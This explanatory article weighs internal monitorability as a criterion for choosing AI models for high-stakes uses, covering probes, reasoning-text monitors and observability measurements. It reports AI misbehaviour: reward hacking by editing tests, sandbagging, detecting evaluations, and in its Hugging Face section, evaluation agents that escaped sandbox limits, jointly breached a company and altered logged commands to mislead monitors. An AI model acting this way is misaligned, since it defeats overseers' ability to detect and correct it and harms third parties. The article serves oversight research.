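# Should internal monitorability be a criterion when choosing AI models for high-stakes use?

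## What it means to monitor a model from the inside

Internal monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what an AI model is doing, and whether it is going wrong, using evidence from inside the model as well as its outputs and actions. The internal evidence consists of the numbers a model computes as it works and the text many models write for themselves before they answer. Hospitals, banks and power companies usually compare models on capability, price and security. Whether they should also compare internal monitorability is a newer question, and it is becoming more pressing as companies give AI systems longer tasks and more freedom to act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests the most capable models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let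 AISI's monitors work are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### From text to activations to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. They exist only while the model processes a particular text, whereas its parameters are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers that each produce 4,096 numbers per token. One token therefore produces about 131,000 activations, and a thousand-token medical note produces about 131 million, which no person can make sense of by looking at them.

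After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one. The probability of the chosen token is a rough measure of the model's confidence in its output. Using this probability counts as monitoring the output, because it doesn't require access to the model's layers.

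Reasoning text, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before it answers or acts. The model produces it one token at a time, like any other output, but it counts as internal evidence because the model uses it as working notes and the user may never see it. A long enough calculation also has to go through written tokens, because one pass through the model's layers allows only a limited number of sequential steps. The tokens carry intermediate results into later passes.

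The share of a model's reasoning that goes through text varies. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) points out that larger models do more computation per token, so more of their reasoning can happen in the activations. Some proposed designs would do all their reasoning in the model's internal state. The experts interviewed for UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* disagreed about whether such designs will become dominant.

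An invented example shows what a monitor could find at each point. A hospital's model reads the notes of a child who weighs 20 kg and orders an adult dose of a drug.

| Where a monitor looks | What is there | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Numbers that need a trained classifier to read them | A high score for "this dose is probably wrong" |
| Reasoning text | Sentences | "No weight on file, assume 70 kg" |
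| Answer | The text the user sees, and the model's confidence in it | "400 mg", with 97% confidence |
| Actions | Commands the model sends to other software | An order in the pharmacy system |
| Messages to other AI systems | Requests and replies | A request to a second system to schedule the dose |

AISI has a similar list of four "oversight surfaces": activations, chain of thought, external actions and communication between AI systems. Only the first two are internal. In the example, they are also the only places where anything looks wrong, unless whoever checks the order knows the child's weight.

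### Monitors, probes and what they catch

A monitor is any person, program or second model that reads evidence from a running system and flags suspect cases. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one advanced AI system review the actions and reasoning text of another. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies monitor the agents they use for their own work. A model reads transcripts of what the agents did and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is a concern and decide what to do. Reviewing transcripts afterwards may be good enough for billing, but a hospital would want the monitor to check drug orders before they go out.

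Reading activations takes a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them. The most common kind is linear. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer, the probe computes

score = **w** · **h** + b,

which means that it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on many examples, records the activations, labels each example according to whether the property is present, and fits **w** and b to the labels. The model itself does not change. For Llama 3.1 8B, such a probe has 4,097 numbers of its own, against the model's eight billion, so it costs almost nothing to run.

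A probe's usefulness depends on which property it detects. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by cheating on the test instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in this result. Even if its probes work perfectly, a hospital could not use them to detect wrong doses.

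A monitor's flag rate is the share of cases it sends for review, and its catch rate is the share of the model's errors or misbehaviour that it flags. The catch rate means little without the flag rate. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 40 wrong, and its monitor has a flag rate of 20%, so it sends 200 cases to staff. If those include 24 of the errors, the catch rate is 60%. But picking 200 cases at random would catch about 8 errors, so the monitor catches about 16 more a day than random review would, and staff have to read 176 correct cases to find the 24 errors.

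### How OpenAI and AISI define monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses an earlier definition of monitorability, "the degree to which we can identify particular aspects of a model's actions", for instance whether an action will cause harm. The company's 2025 post similarly described it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. These properties can be bad, such as deception, or harmless, such as whether the model relied on a hint in the question. OpenAI also calls monitorability two-sided, because it depends on the monitor as well as the model. A more capable monitor extracts more information from the same evidence, and some models' thoughts are harder to follow than others'.

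UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell what a system is doing and "whether it is functioning as intended" from its actions, outputs and any other evidence they have. AISI wants monitoring to detect ordinary mistakes, among other things. In the institute's research paper from the same day, Taylor and colleagues define monitorability more narrowly, as how far a monitor can catch an agent's bad behaviour.

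The definitions overlap a good deal, but their differences matter to a buyer. OpenAI's treats monitorability as how often a monitor correctly predicts a chosen property. This is easy to score but leaves open which properties to choose. AISI's primer uses the system's intended function as the standard, so someone has to specify that function before measuring anything. That is closer to what a hospital needs, since a wrong dose harms the patient whether it came from misbehavior or an ordinary mistake. AISI's narrower formula is hard to apply when a model rarely misbehaves in tests, because the monitor has few cases to catch. OpenAI's definition allows testing on harmless properties instead, though OpenAI concedes that nobody knows how well those results predict real failures.

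A payments system that logs every transfer could do well on both definitions with a monitor that reads only the log, because neither definition requires anyone to look inside the model. Internal monitorability counts only what the activations and the reasoning text add to such outside evidence. Any score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same monitor on both, or at least an equal effort to build a good one for each.

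### Explainability, interpretability, faithfulness and access

Explainability concerns the reasons an organisation can give to a person affected by a decision. A bank that refuses a loan may tell the applicant that her income was too low for the amount. That reason may well be true, and she can dispute it, but it doesn't help the bank find other refusals that were mistakes. A probe can flag a likely mistake without giving a reason the applicant could dispute.

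Interpretability is the attempt to understand which parts of a network do what and how they produce the answer. A monitor can work without this understanding. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) notes that a successful probe shows what a simple readout can extract from the activations, and that the model may not use that information in its own computation. Understanding the mechanism can lead to better monitors, and OpenAI expects the two approaches to complement each other. But a buyer can measure a monitor's catch rate today without a theory of how the model works.

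Reasoning text is faithful if it reports the computation that actually produced the answer. Monitoring does not require full faithfulness. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) mentions experiments in which AI systems cheated on a programming task by altering a test so that the existing code would pass. If a model writes that it is going to change the test, a monitor can catch the cheating, even if the rest of the text is a poor account of what happened inside the model. Faithfulness is also not sufficient, since a human reader could not use a perfectly faithful text written in a private shorthand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores reasoning text on legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the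 reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

White-box access is permission to inspect a model's parameters and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its users can run it and read its activations. A closed model runs only on its vendor's service, and the vendor decides what users see of its internals. Even with complete access, an organisation may find nothing useful in a model.

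### Three cases that pull these apart

Open weights do not guarantee that a monitor can read a particular property from a model's activations. Carmichael trained linear probes on Meta's open-weight Llama models to read how badly a model was predicting the next token, beyond what its output confidence already showed, a quantity the paper calls observability. The model with one billion parameters had a readable signal, but the models with three and eight billion had none at any layer tested. Researchers have full access to all three and can study their mechanisms, so a buyer who took open weights as a sign of monitorability would have been wrong about two of the three. The result covers only one property in small models, and the same activations might hold a good signal for something else, such as whether a user is asking for something harmful. A user can also prompt these models to reason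 step by step in text, which a monitor can read too.

Suppose the vendor of a closed model runs excellent probes that no customer can check. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers are starting to use linear probes in some products. The vendor can monitor such a model, but for the hospital that buys it, monitorability depends on the model and the hospital's own monitor, which receives only what the vendor's service returns. The vendor's probes could still protect patients if they target the errors the hospital worries about and the vendor passes on the alerts. Probes for hacking attempts, for example, would not catch wrong drug doses. Until someone with white-box access tests the probes, the hospital has only the vendor's assurance and cannot rank this model against a rival whose vendor offers the same assurance.

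The remaining case is a model that writes fluent reasoning but leaves out what drove the answer. Researchers can produce this case on purpose by asking a model the same question many times, with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives the hinted answer far more often with the hint, the hint must have caused many of those answers. The researchers then check whether a monitor can find the hint's influence in the reasoning text. A tidy argument for the hinted answer that never mentions the hint is legible, and a person could follow it to the same conclusion, so it could score well on coverage too. It would even pass as an explanation to a customer. But it is unfaithful as an account of what caused the answer, and a monitor reading it would miss the hint's influence.

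How often this happens depends on the property. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but monitorability was very low on a task about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. More recently, OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on its model Astra, quoted in the critical post *Astra is hard to monitor*, that Astra's reasoning text contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The model's activations may still carry the missing information, but someone would have to train a probe to find out.

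### High-stakes uses, and who does the choosing

UK AISI gives critical national infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research as examples of high-stakes settings, and notes that the potential harm grows with an AI agent's access. But the stakes depend more on what the model is used for than on which organisation uses it. A use is high-stakes if a wrong output or action can injure people, make them lose money or their livelihood, or interrupt an essential service before ordinary checks would correct the error. If a hospital uses the same model for its drug orders and its newsletter, only the drug orders are a high-stakes use.

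Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, choose which model to use. They also decide which monitors to run and how many flagged cases their staff can review, so they need catch rates for their own kind of error at a flag rate their staff can handle. Auditors test claims on someone else's behalf. They matter most for closed models, because a vendor may let an auditor under contract see internals that it would never show to a customer. Regulators rarely pick a model, but they can narrow the field by requiring vendors to disclose test results or by setting a minimum for certain uses. Setting a minimum requires a measure that works across many models and vendors, which is much harder to provide than one that helps a single hospital choose between two models.

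## The argument for the criterion, and whether checking outputs is enough

The argument for comparing models on internal monitorability has six premises:

1. Some high-stakes failures do not show in a model's outputs in time to prevent the harm.
2. The model's activations or reasoning text contain evidence of those failures.
3. The models an organisation is choosing between differ in how much of this evidence a monitor can read.
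4. The organisation, or someone it trusts, can measure the difference before choosing.
5. The harm avoided is worth the performance or money that the more monitorable model costs.
6. If buyers ask for monitorability, vendors will supply more of it.

The first five premises must hold for the criterion to help an organisation choose a model for its own use. A hospital gains nothing from considering how readable a model's internals are if staff can spot every dangerous output in time, or if the internals contain no trace of the failures that matter. The sixth premise matters more to regulators and very large buyers, since a hospital can benefit from picking the better of two models even if no vendor changes its product.

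The words "in time" matter because nearly every serious failure becomes visible eventually, when a patient falls ill or money goes missing. Delaney and colleagues point out that a monitor that reads reasoning text can step in when the text expresses a worrying intention, before the model acts on it. But a pharmacist who checks each order before a nurse gives the drug can also catch errors in time, without access to the model's internals.

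### How outputs can hide a failure

Some wrong outputs look right to anyone who lacks a piece of information. The 400 mg order for the 20 kg child, for example, looks right to someone who doesn't know the patient is a child, because 400 mg is an ordinary adult dose. Other outputs are never tested. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant has no chance to repay it, so the bank cannot find out which refusals were mistakes.

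The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made an influential case against relying on opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She objected to building an opaque model and then a second, simpler one to explain it. She argued that the explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original everywhere, it could replace it. Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and uses more than a hundred pieces of information. If a clerk mistypes one of them, the judge sees only a plausible risk score. Rudin's group had built a short list of rules that predicted about as well using little more than age, sex and past offences. She proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model when an interpretable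 one performs equally well.

Rudin wants people to be able to follow a model's whole computation, which is more than monitorability requires. That is realistic for decisions based on a table of facts about a person, and a bank considering a language model for credit scoring should first ask whether a simple scorecard would do. But nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a patient's notes or run a software project. For those tasks, what still applies from her argument is that when two models perform equally well, the one people can inspect is the better choice. That rule doesn't settle how much performance to give up when the inspectable model performs worse.

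*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues from accountability instead. It says that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. It opens with the rogue-agent incidents of 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

In such a case, the output shows that an agent sent a false tip, but it may not show whether the agent misread a document or followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page. Different people are to blame in each case, and the model's internals could help tell them apart, so there is a reason to keep internal evidence even when no monitor prevented the harm. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what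 evidence they must keep. Reasoning text is more practical to store than activations. The activations of Llama 3.1 8B for a single 1,000-token note would fill about 260 megabytes at two bytes per number, while the text takes up a few kilobytes.

Internal evidence would not settle every question of accountability, since no probe would show where a model's training data came from. A *Lawfare* review of Ashley Deeks's book on AI in national security describes how government lawyers will struggle to judge whether AI-powered operations are legal, partly because they cannot trace that data.

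### What monitoring would have shown in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with each other. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

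OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had monitors reading the reasoning text in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents. It had not switched them on for these evaluations. The reasoning text contained plenty for them to find:

| Date | What happened | From an agent's reasoning text |
| --- | --- | --- |
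| 10 July | An agent recovered 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | "We now have existing HF accounts." |
| 11 July | Agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers | "Actual arbitrary command execution achieved on HF worker" |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flagged unusual use of credentials and led staff to the agents | |

Another agent's reasoning text described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". A reader needs no specialist knowledge of neural networks to find that suspicious. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and about nine days before the alert that actually led to the agents.

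This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for reasoning text, but the estimate probably overstates the monitor's performance. OpenAI was assessing its own system after the event, and had used hindsight in its retrospective reviews to improve the monitor's recall on the kinds of behaviour involved. It also gives no flag rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless runs would have alerted the security team too. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, and for its most severe alerts OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

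The incident supports the first premise less well, because there was also plenty of evidence outside the models. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, a safeguard it uses in its products, on a set of the agents' runs and found that the system would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. One OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. Better coverage and faster escalation might have stopped the attack without anyone reading the models' reasoning.

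Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, draws roughly this lesson for companies that use agents. He writes that firms protect themselves against rogue employees by limiting access and watching the network, without reading anyone's mind. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the investigation, who had to rely on AI models to analyse the logs and found their work often wrong or missing key details. This is a stronger objection to using reasoning text to reconstruct events than to using it to raise an alarm. Greenblatt's team had to work out what hundreds of agents were doing together from about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. A monitor only has to flag one passage for a human to check, although it has to do so across far more text and without too many false alarms.

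One finding does favour the first premise. Agents developed a way to make the record of a run show a different command from the one they ran, and METR found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A monitor that read only the recorded commands would have seen the altered versions. If it also read the reasoning text, it might have seen the plan to alter the record.

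### Which failures leave internal evidence

Other work on reasoning text supports the same conclusion as the incident. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, says that reading the reasoning text of current models has proven effective for detecting misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, regards the text as an imperfect signal that often correlates meaningfully with a model's high-level reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments a developer gives for believing that a system is safe enough. These are mostly the views of companies that build the models, but the companies have put them into practice at some expense. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several organisations, is more cautious. It traces many of the risks of advanced agents to their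 opacity and recommends monitoring the reasoning text alongside other safety methods, because the text's value may be fragile.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misbehaviour. An agent that breaks into a server has to take many steps, and it usually works them out in text. An ordinary mistake may leave far fewer traces. If a clerk types the child's weight as 70 kg, the model can calculate the dose correctly for that weight and still order the wrong amount. Its internals contain no sign of error because the error was already in the input. The same may be true when a model has learned a false fact in training and has no information that contradicts it. But if the weight is missing and the model guesses, a monitor could detect the guess. A hospital should therefore list its likely failures and ask, for each, whether the model would have had any information that something was wrong.

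### The open-box fallacy

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations put too much weight on what happens inside a model. It accepts that evidence about internals is relevant to deployment and can reveal failures that benchmarks miss, but calls it a fallacy to make this evidence the decisive condition for deployment.

They argue first that permission should be given for a specific use rather than for a model, because a model can do well on one task and badly on a similar one. In a field experiment they cite, consultants with AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities, they were 19 percentage points less likely to produce a correct solution than consultants without it. A hospital that knew a model was transparent in general would still not know whether its drug orders were among the tasks the model does well.

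Konrad and colleagues' second argument is that societies have always relied on experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Licensing a surgeon requires evidence that she is competent in a defined role, monitoring of her results, exposure to malpractice claims and a procedure for revoking the licence, but not "a theory of her cognition". They conclude that transparency is unnecessary where somebody can check the outputs independently. Elsewhere it is not sufficient, since a perfectly transparent system may still have no one who monitors it, answers for it or can withdraw it. They would authorise a deployment only if it met every one of six conditions of this kind.

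The philosopher Alex John London had made a similar argument from medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and why lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that patients got better justified both drugs. Medicine also has a long record of treatments that fit the accepted theory of a disease but turned out to be useless or harmful. London concluded that hospitals should care more about whether a system's accuracy on a defined task has held up in careful tests than about whether anyone can explain the system. Insisting on explanations could harm patients if it meant using less accurate systems.

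London's comparison works best for a narrow tool that stays the same, such as a program that reads one type of scan. A drug sold after a trial is the same molecule that the patients took, but a hospital's language model may get a new version, new instructions or access to more software a month after it is tested. The hospital is then using a somewhat different system from the one that was tested.

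London objects to requiring an explanation of how a system works before anyone may use it, as do Konrad and colleagues. The criterion is less strict, because a monitor needs no such explanation and a buyer who compares monitorability treats it as one consideration among several. Konrad and colleagues even make monitoring after release one of their conditions, and a good probe could help to meet it. But their argument restricts the criterion in two ways. A single monitorability score for a model is not much use, because the buyer needs a catch rate for a particular job. The score should also count for little where staff can check outputs cheaply and before any harm occurs.

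They also respond to the objection that only interpretability can detect deceptive internal objectives, writing that they "accept the premise and contest the conclusion". They say that inspecting the internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect such an objective, and is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. They deny that it is sufficient, citing a clinical model whose activations revealed hazards far more often than its outputs dealt with them. But a monitor would only need to detect the hazard and pass the case to a person. For deceptive models, they therefore come close to granting the first two premises. How much this matters to a hospital depends on how likely deception is in its own use of a model, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

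### How far the surgeon analogy goes

The analogy holds when people can count outcomes. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can compare the readings with later biopsies. After a few thousand scans, it will know the model's error rate at least as well as it knows a radiologist's. Many institutions don't count outcomes. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found a prospective study for monitoring after approval in only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. More counting would fix that, without requiring access to the model's activations.

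Liability also covers ordinary professional uses. If a hospital acts on a model's bad advice, an injured patient can sue the hospital much as she could over a surgeon's mistake. Responsibility is less clear when an agent does something nobody told it to do, which AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) describes as an untested legal question. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. Liability can influence a surgeon directly because she has her own career to lose, but it can influence a model only through the company that trains it or the organisation that uses it.

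Counting outcomes works badly for rare catastrophes. If a model fails disastrously with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a failure happens once in 100,000 cases, a test of 1,000 cases will miss it 99% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a hospital would need to test about 300,000 cases similar to those the model will handle in use, without a single failure. An agent with access to a power grid could cut off a city in one rare failure, whereas a surgeon's rare disaster can harm only the patient being operated on. Internal evidence could help if warning signs, such as a plan to bypass a safety check, are more common than disasters. It does not remove the statistical problem altogether, because nobody can directly measure how often a monitor catches failures that have never happened.

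Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. It scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while humans scored 0.92. Konrad and colleagues also cite research in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities after being told or trained to do so.

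A surgeon, like a model, may be unusually careful when she is being examined, but senior colleagues then watch her operate for years. Konrad and colleagues would address the problem by using a wider range of evaluators instead of a more transparent model. That helps if some of the evaluators can build tests that the model does not recognise. A monitor that reads the model's internals during real use does not depend on realistic tests in the same way, although a probe trained only on test cases may inherit part of the problem.

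Finally, copies of a model share the same faults, whereas doctors make different mistakes, some of which their colleagues catch. Suppose that 200 hospitals use the same model and each gives it 1,000 drug orders a day. A fault that affects one order in 10,000 will harm about 20 patients a day, but each hospital will see only one case every ten days and may attribute it to chance. If it takes a month to notice the pattern, the fault will have harmed about 600 patients. This is a reason to pool incident reports as well as to look inside the model. With pooled reports, the hospitals could notice the pattern within days, and the cause would be easier to find because they all use the same model.

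Hospitals do collect some evidence of how surgeons reason. A surgeon writes a note after each operation, and when a patient dies unexpectedly, her colleagues may ask her to explain her decisions at a review meeting. Her account can be incomplete or self-serving, but hospitals still find it useful. A model's reasoning text is similar evidence, but the model writes it before acting, so a monitor can use it to prevent harm as well as to explain it.

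### Uses for which outputs are not enough

Whether the first premise holds depends on who could recognise a wrong output, and when. Konrad and colleagues distinguish between formal checks (such as a computer-checked proof), empirical checks (such as clinical trials) and institutional checks (such as an appeal against a decision). A formal check can be done before any harm occurs. Empirical checks usually rely on counting failures that have already happened, and an appeal starts after the decision has been made.

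| Use | Who can recognise a wrong output, and when | Are outputs enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program code with a computer-checked proof | A proof checker, before release | Yes, if the specification is right |
| Drug orders reviewed by a pharmacist | The pharmacist, before the patient gets the drug | Mostly, if she has the patient's details and enough time |
| Reading scans | A doctor with the biopsy result, often weeks later | For the overall error rate, but not for protecting each patient |
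| Refusing loans | Nobody, for most refusals | No |
| Analysis that the staff are not expert enough to check | An outside expert, if anyone asks one | Often not |
| An agent that controls payments or grid equipment | Staff, possibly after the damage | No, unless limits on its access hold |

When nobody can check a model's outputs, Konrad and colleagues would forbid it to make consequential decisions by itself but let it advise a named person who is accountable for the decision. That is a sensible default, but that person can't check the advice either, and after a few hundred good recommendations she may stop trying. With evidence from the model's internals, she could at least tell which cases deserve her attention.

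The loan refusals satisfy the first premise, because the bank cannot see its mistakes, but they may fail the second. The model may have no information about which refused applicants would have repaid, so there may be nothing for a probe to find. Agents with wide access fit both premises best, because their actions can do damage before anyone reviews them and their longer plans tend to appear in reasoning text. Restricting an agent's permissions can change this. If the agent may only propose a payment, and a clerk who can see the invoice has to approve it, checking the output may be enough.

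## Measuring how much a model's activations reveal

Carmichael's work on observability is the most direct attempt so far to measure how models differ in what their activations reveal. He tested 26 language models from seven families and found threefold differences in observability between some models of about the same size.

### From a raw probe score to observability

The test uses Wikipedia articles. The model's loss at each position in an article is

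loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave the token only 0.01, the loss is 4.6. An "error" in this test is therefore a bad guess about the next word of an article, which is not the same as a wrong answer to a question.

Output confidence, here the highest probability the model gives to any token, often gives a bad guess away. If no token gets more than 20%, for example, the guess is probably bad. The activations contain this information too, because the model computes its output from them. A probe trained to predict loss will therefore learn, in part, to read confidence, which the output shows anyway. Carmichael removes this part in four steps:

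1. He runs the model on the articles and records the loss, the confidence and one layer's activations for every token. He also records the activation norm, which is the overall size of the activations (the square root of the sum of their squares).
2. He fits a simple formula that predicts loss from confidence and norm. The residual is the actual loss minus the predicted loss.
3. He labels a token 1 if its residual is above zero, meaning that the model did worse than its confidence suggested, and 0 otherwise. He then trains a linear probe to predict these labels from the activations.
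4. On new articles, he measures how well the probe's scores track the loss after removing whatever confidence and norm can explain.

For example, a model might be 90% confident in its top prediction at two positions. At the first, the prediction is right, and the loss is 0.1. At the second, the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1%, and the loss is 4.6. If the formula predicts a loss of 0.5 for both, the residuals are −0.4 and +4.1, so the labels are 0 and 1. Because the model is equally confident at both positions, the probe has to find some other difference in the activations.

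The last step uses a partial Spearman correlation. An ordinary Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they have the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The partial version first removes from both rankings what a third ranking can predict. With a single control, the formula is

ρ(s, l | c) = (ρ_sl − ρ_sc · ρ_lc) / √((1 − ρ_sc²)(1 − ρ_lc²)),

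where s is the probe's score, l the loss and c the confidence. To take invented numbers, let the score have a correlation of 0.5 with loss and −0.5 with confidence, and let confidence have a correlation of −0.7 with loss. The partial correlation is then (0.5 − 0.35) / 0.62, or about 0.24, which is less than half of the raw 0.5. Carmichael controls for norm at the same time, which makes the calculation longer but does not change the idea.

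Even after this, the probe might be detecting something that a closer analysis of the output would reveal. Carmichael therefore also controls for the predictions of a small neural network trained to predict loss from the model's final layer, just before the output. Any remaining correlation comes from information that the probe found in an earlier layer and the small network did not recover from the final one.

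He treats an observability of 0.15 or less as showing no usable signal because probes with random weights, shuffled labels or too little training data score around or below that level.

### What the controls remove

On GPT-2 124M, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the probe's scores correlate with loss at 0.514 before any controls. Controlling for confidence and norm reduces the correlation to 0.289. Across 14 models, the same controls remove 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, and between 44% and 76% in individual models. More than half of a raw probe's apparent signal therefore usually comes from the model's output confidence.

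Raw scores can also put models in the wrong order:

| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Confidence and norm | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Confidence, norm and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B has higher raw scores than GPT-2, but GPT-2 ranks higher with the standard controls. A vendor that advertises a probe's accuracy without such controls therefore tells the buyer very little about what the activations add.

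The last row suggests that the standard controls may miss some of the evidence in a model's output. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. Anyone who can see all the output probabilities can calculate it, so it is also output evidence. Controlling for it lowers Qwen 2.5 7B's score to 0.103, which is below Carmichael's threshold for counting a signal as present. He set that threshold for the standard controls, so the comparison is rough. But controlling for entropy removes more of the signal than his final-layer network did, which left this model at 0.137. If the buyer can see the full output probabilities, this model's activations probably add less than its main score implies.

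The remaining signal is small but not a fluke. When Carmichael shuffled the labels on GPT-2, the correlation fell to about 0.01. Twenty probes with different random starting points all scored between 0.279 and 0.284. But a correlation of 0.289 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranked loss that confidence and norm leave unexplained.

### How much models differ

| Model | Observability | After the final-layer control |
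| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.263 | 0.144 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.237 | 0.103 |

Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B have about the same number of parameters, but when Carmichael trained seven probes on each, the worst Qwen probe (0.225) scored more than twice as high as the best Llama probe (0.102). More flexible probes scored slightly higher on Llama 3.2 3B, but never above 0.147. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B share the same basic layout, with equal numbers of layers, activations per token and attention heads (the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens).

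These comparisons are observational. The companies used different training data and methods, and outsiders cannot tell which difference matters. This matters little to a hospital choosing between these two models, since it can measure both, but it cannot use the results to guess how a new model from either company would score. The differences between model families also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

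Most of the models compared were trained only to predict text, whereas a hospital would use a version trained further to follow instructions. In the five Qwen models that Carmichael tested with and without this further training, it changed observability by between −0.009 and +0.097. In Mistral 7B, it raised observability by 0.026. A buyer could therefore expect the ranking to hold, at least for these families.

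### A signal that disappears during training

To look for a cause, Carmichael examined nine models from Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same text with nearly the same method. Three of them, Pythia 410M and two versions of Pythia 1.4B, have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. These three scored between 0.100 and 0.106, while the other six scored between 0.208 and 0.382. Size does not explain the gap, because Pythia 1B is between the low-scoring models in size but scored 0.246.

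Carmichael concludes that, within one training method, a model's configuration determines whether the signal persists, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Among the eight main models, the two with 24 layers and 16 heads scored lowest, which would happen by chance 3.6% of the time. But Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B also share a layout, with 32 layers and 32 heads, and the chance that either pair would score lowest is about 7%. The size of the gap and the second version of Pythia 1.4B strengthen the case. Even so, it rests on a single layout, and no other Pythia model has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so it is impossible to tell which of the two matters.

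The training history is more informative, because researchers can download copies of these models from many stages of training:

| Training text read so far (tokens) | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 2 billion | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 34 billion | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 67 billion | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 134 billion | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 268 billion | 0.206 | 0.125 |
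| 300 billion (end) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

Both models had a clear signal early in training and then lost it. Pythia 1B regained it, while Pythia 1.4B regained it only temporarily. Both models got better at predicting text over the same period, and Pythia 1.4B ended up the better predictor, so ordinary measures of quality would not have shown that the signal was disappearing.

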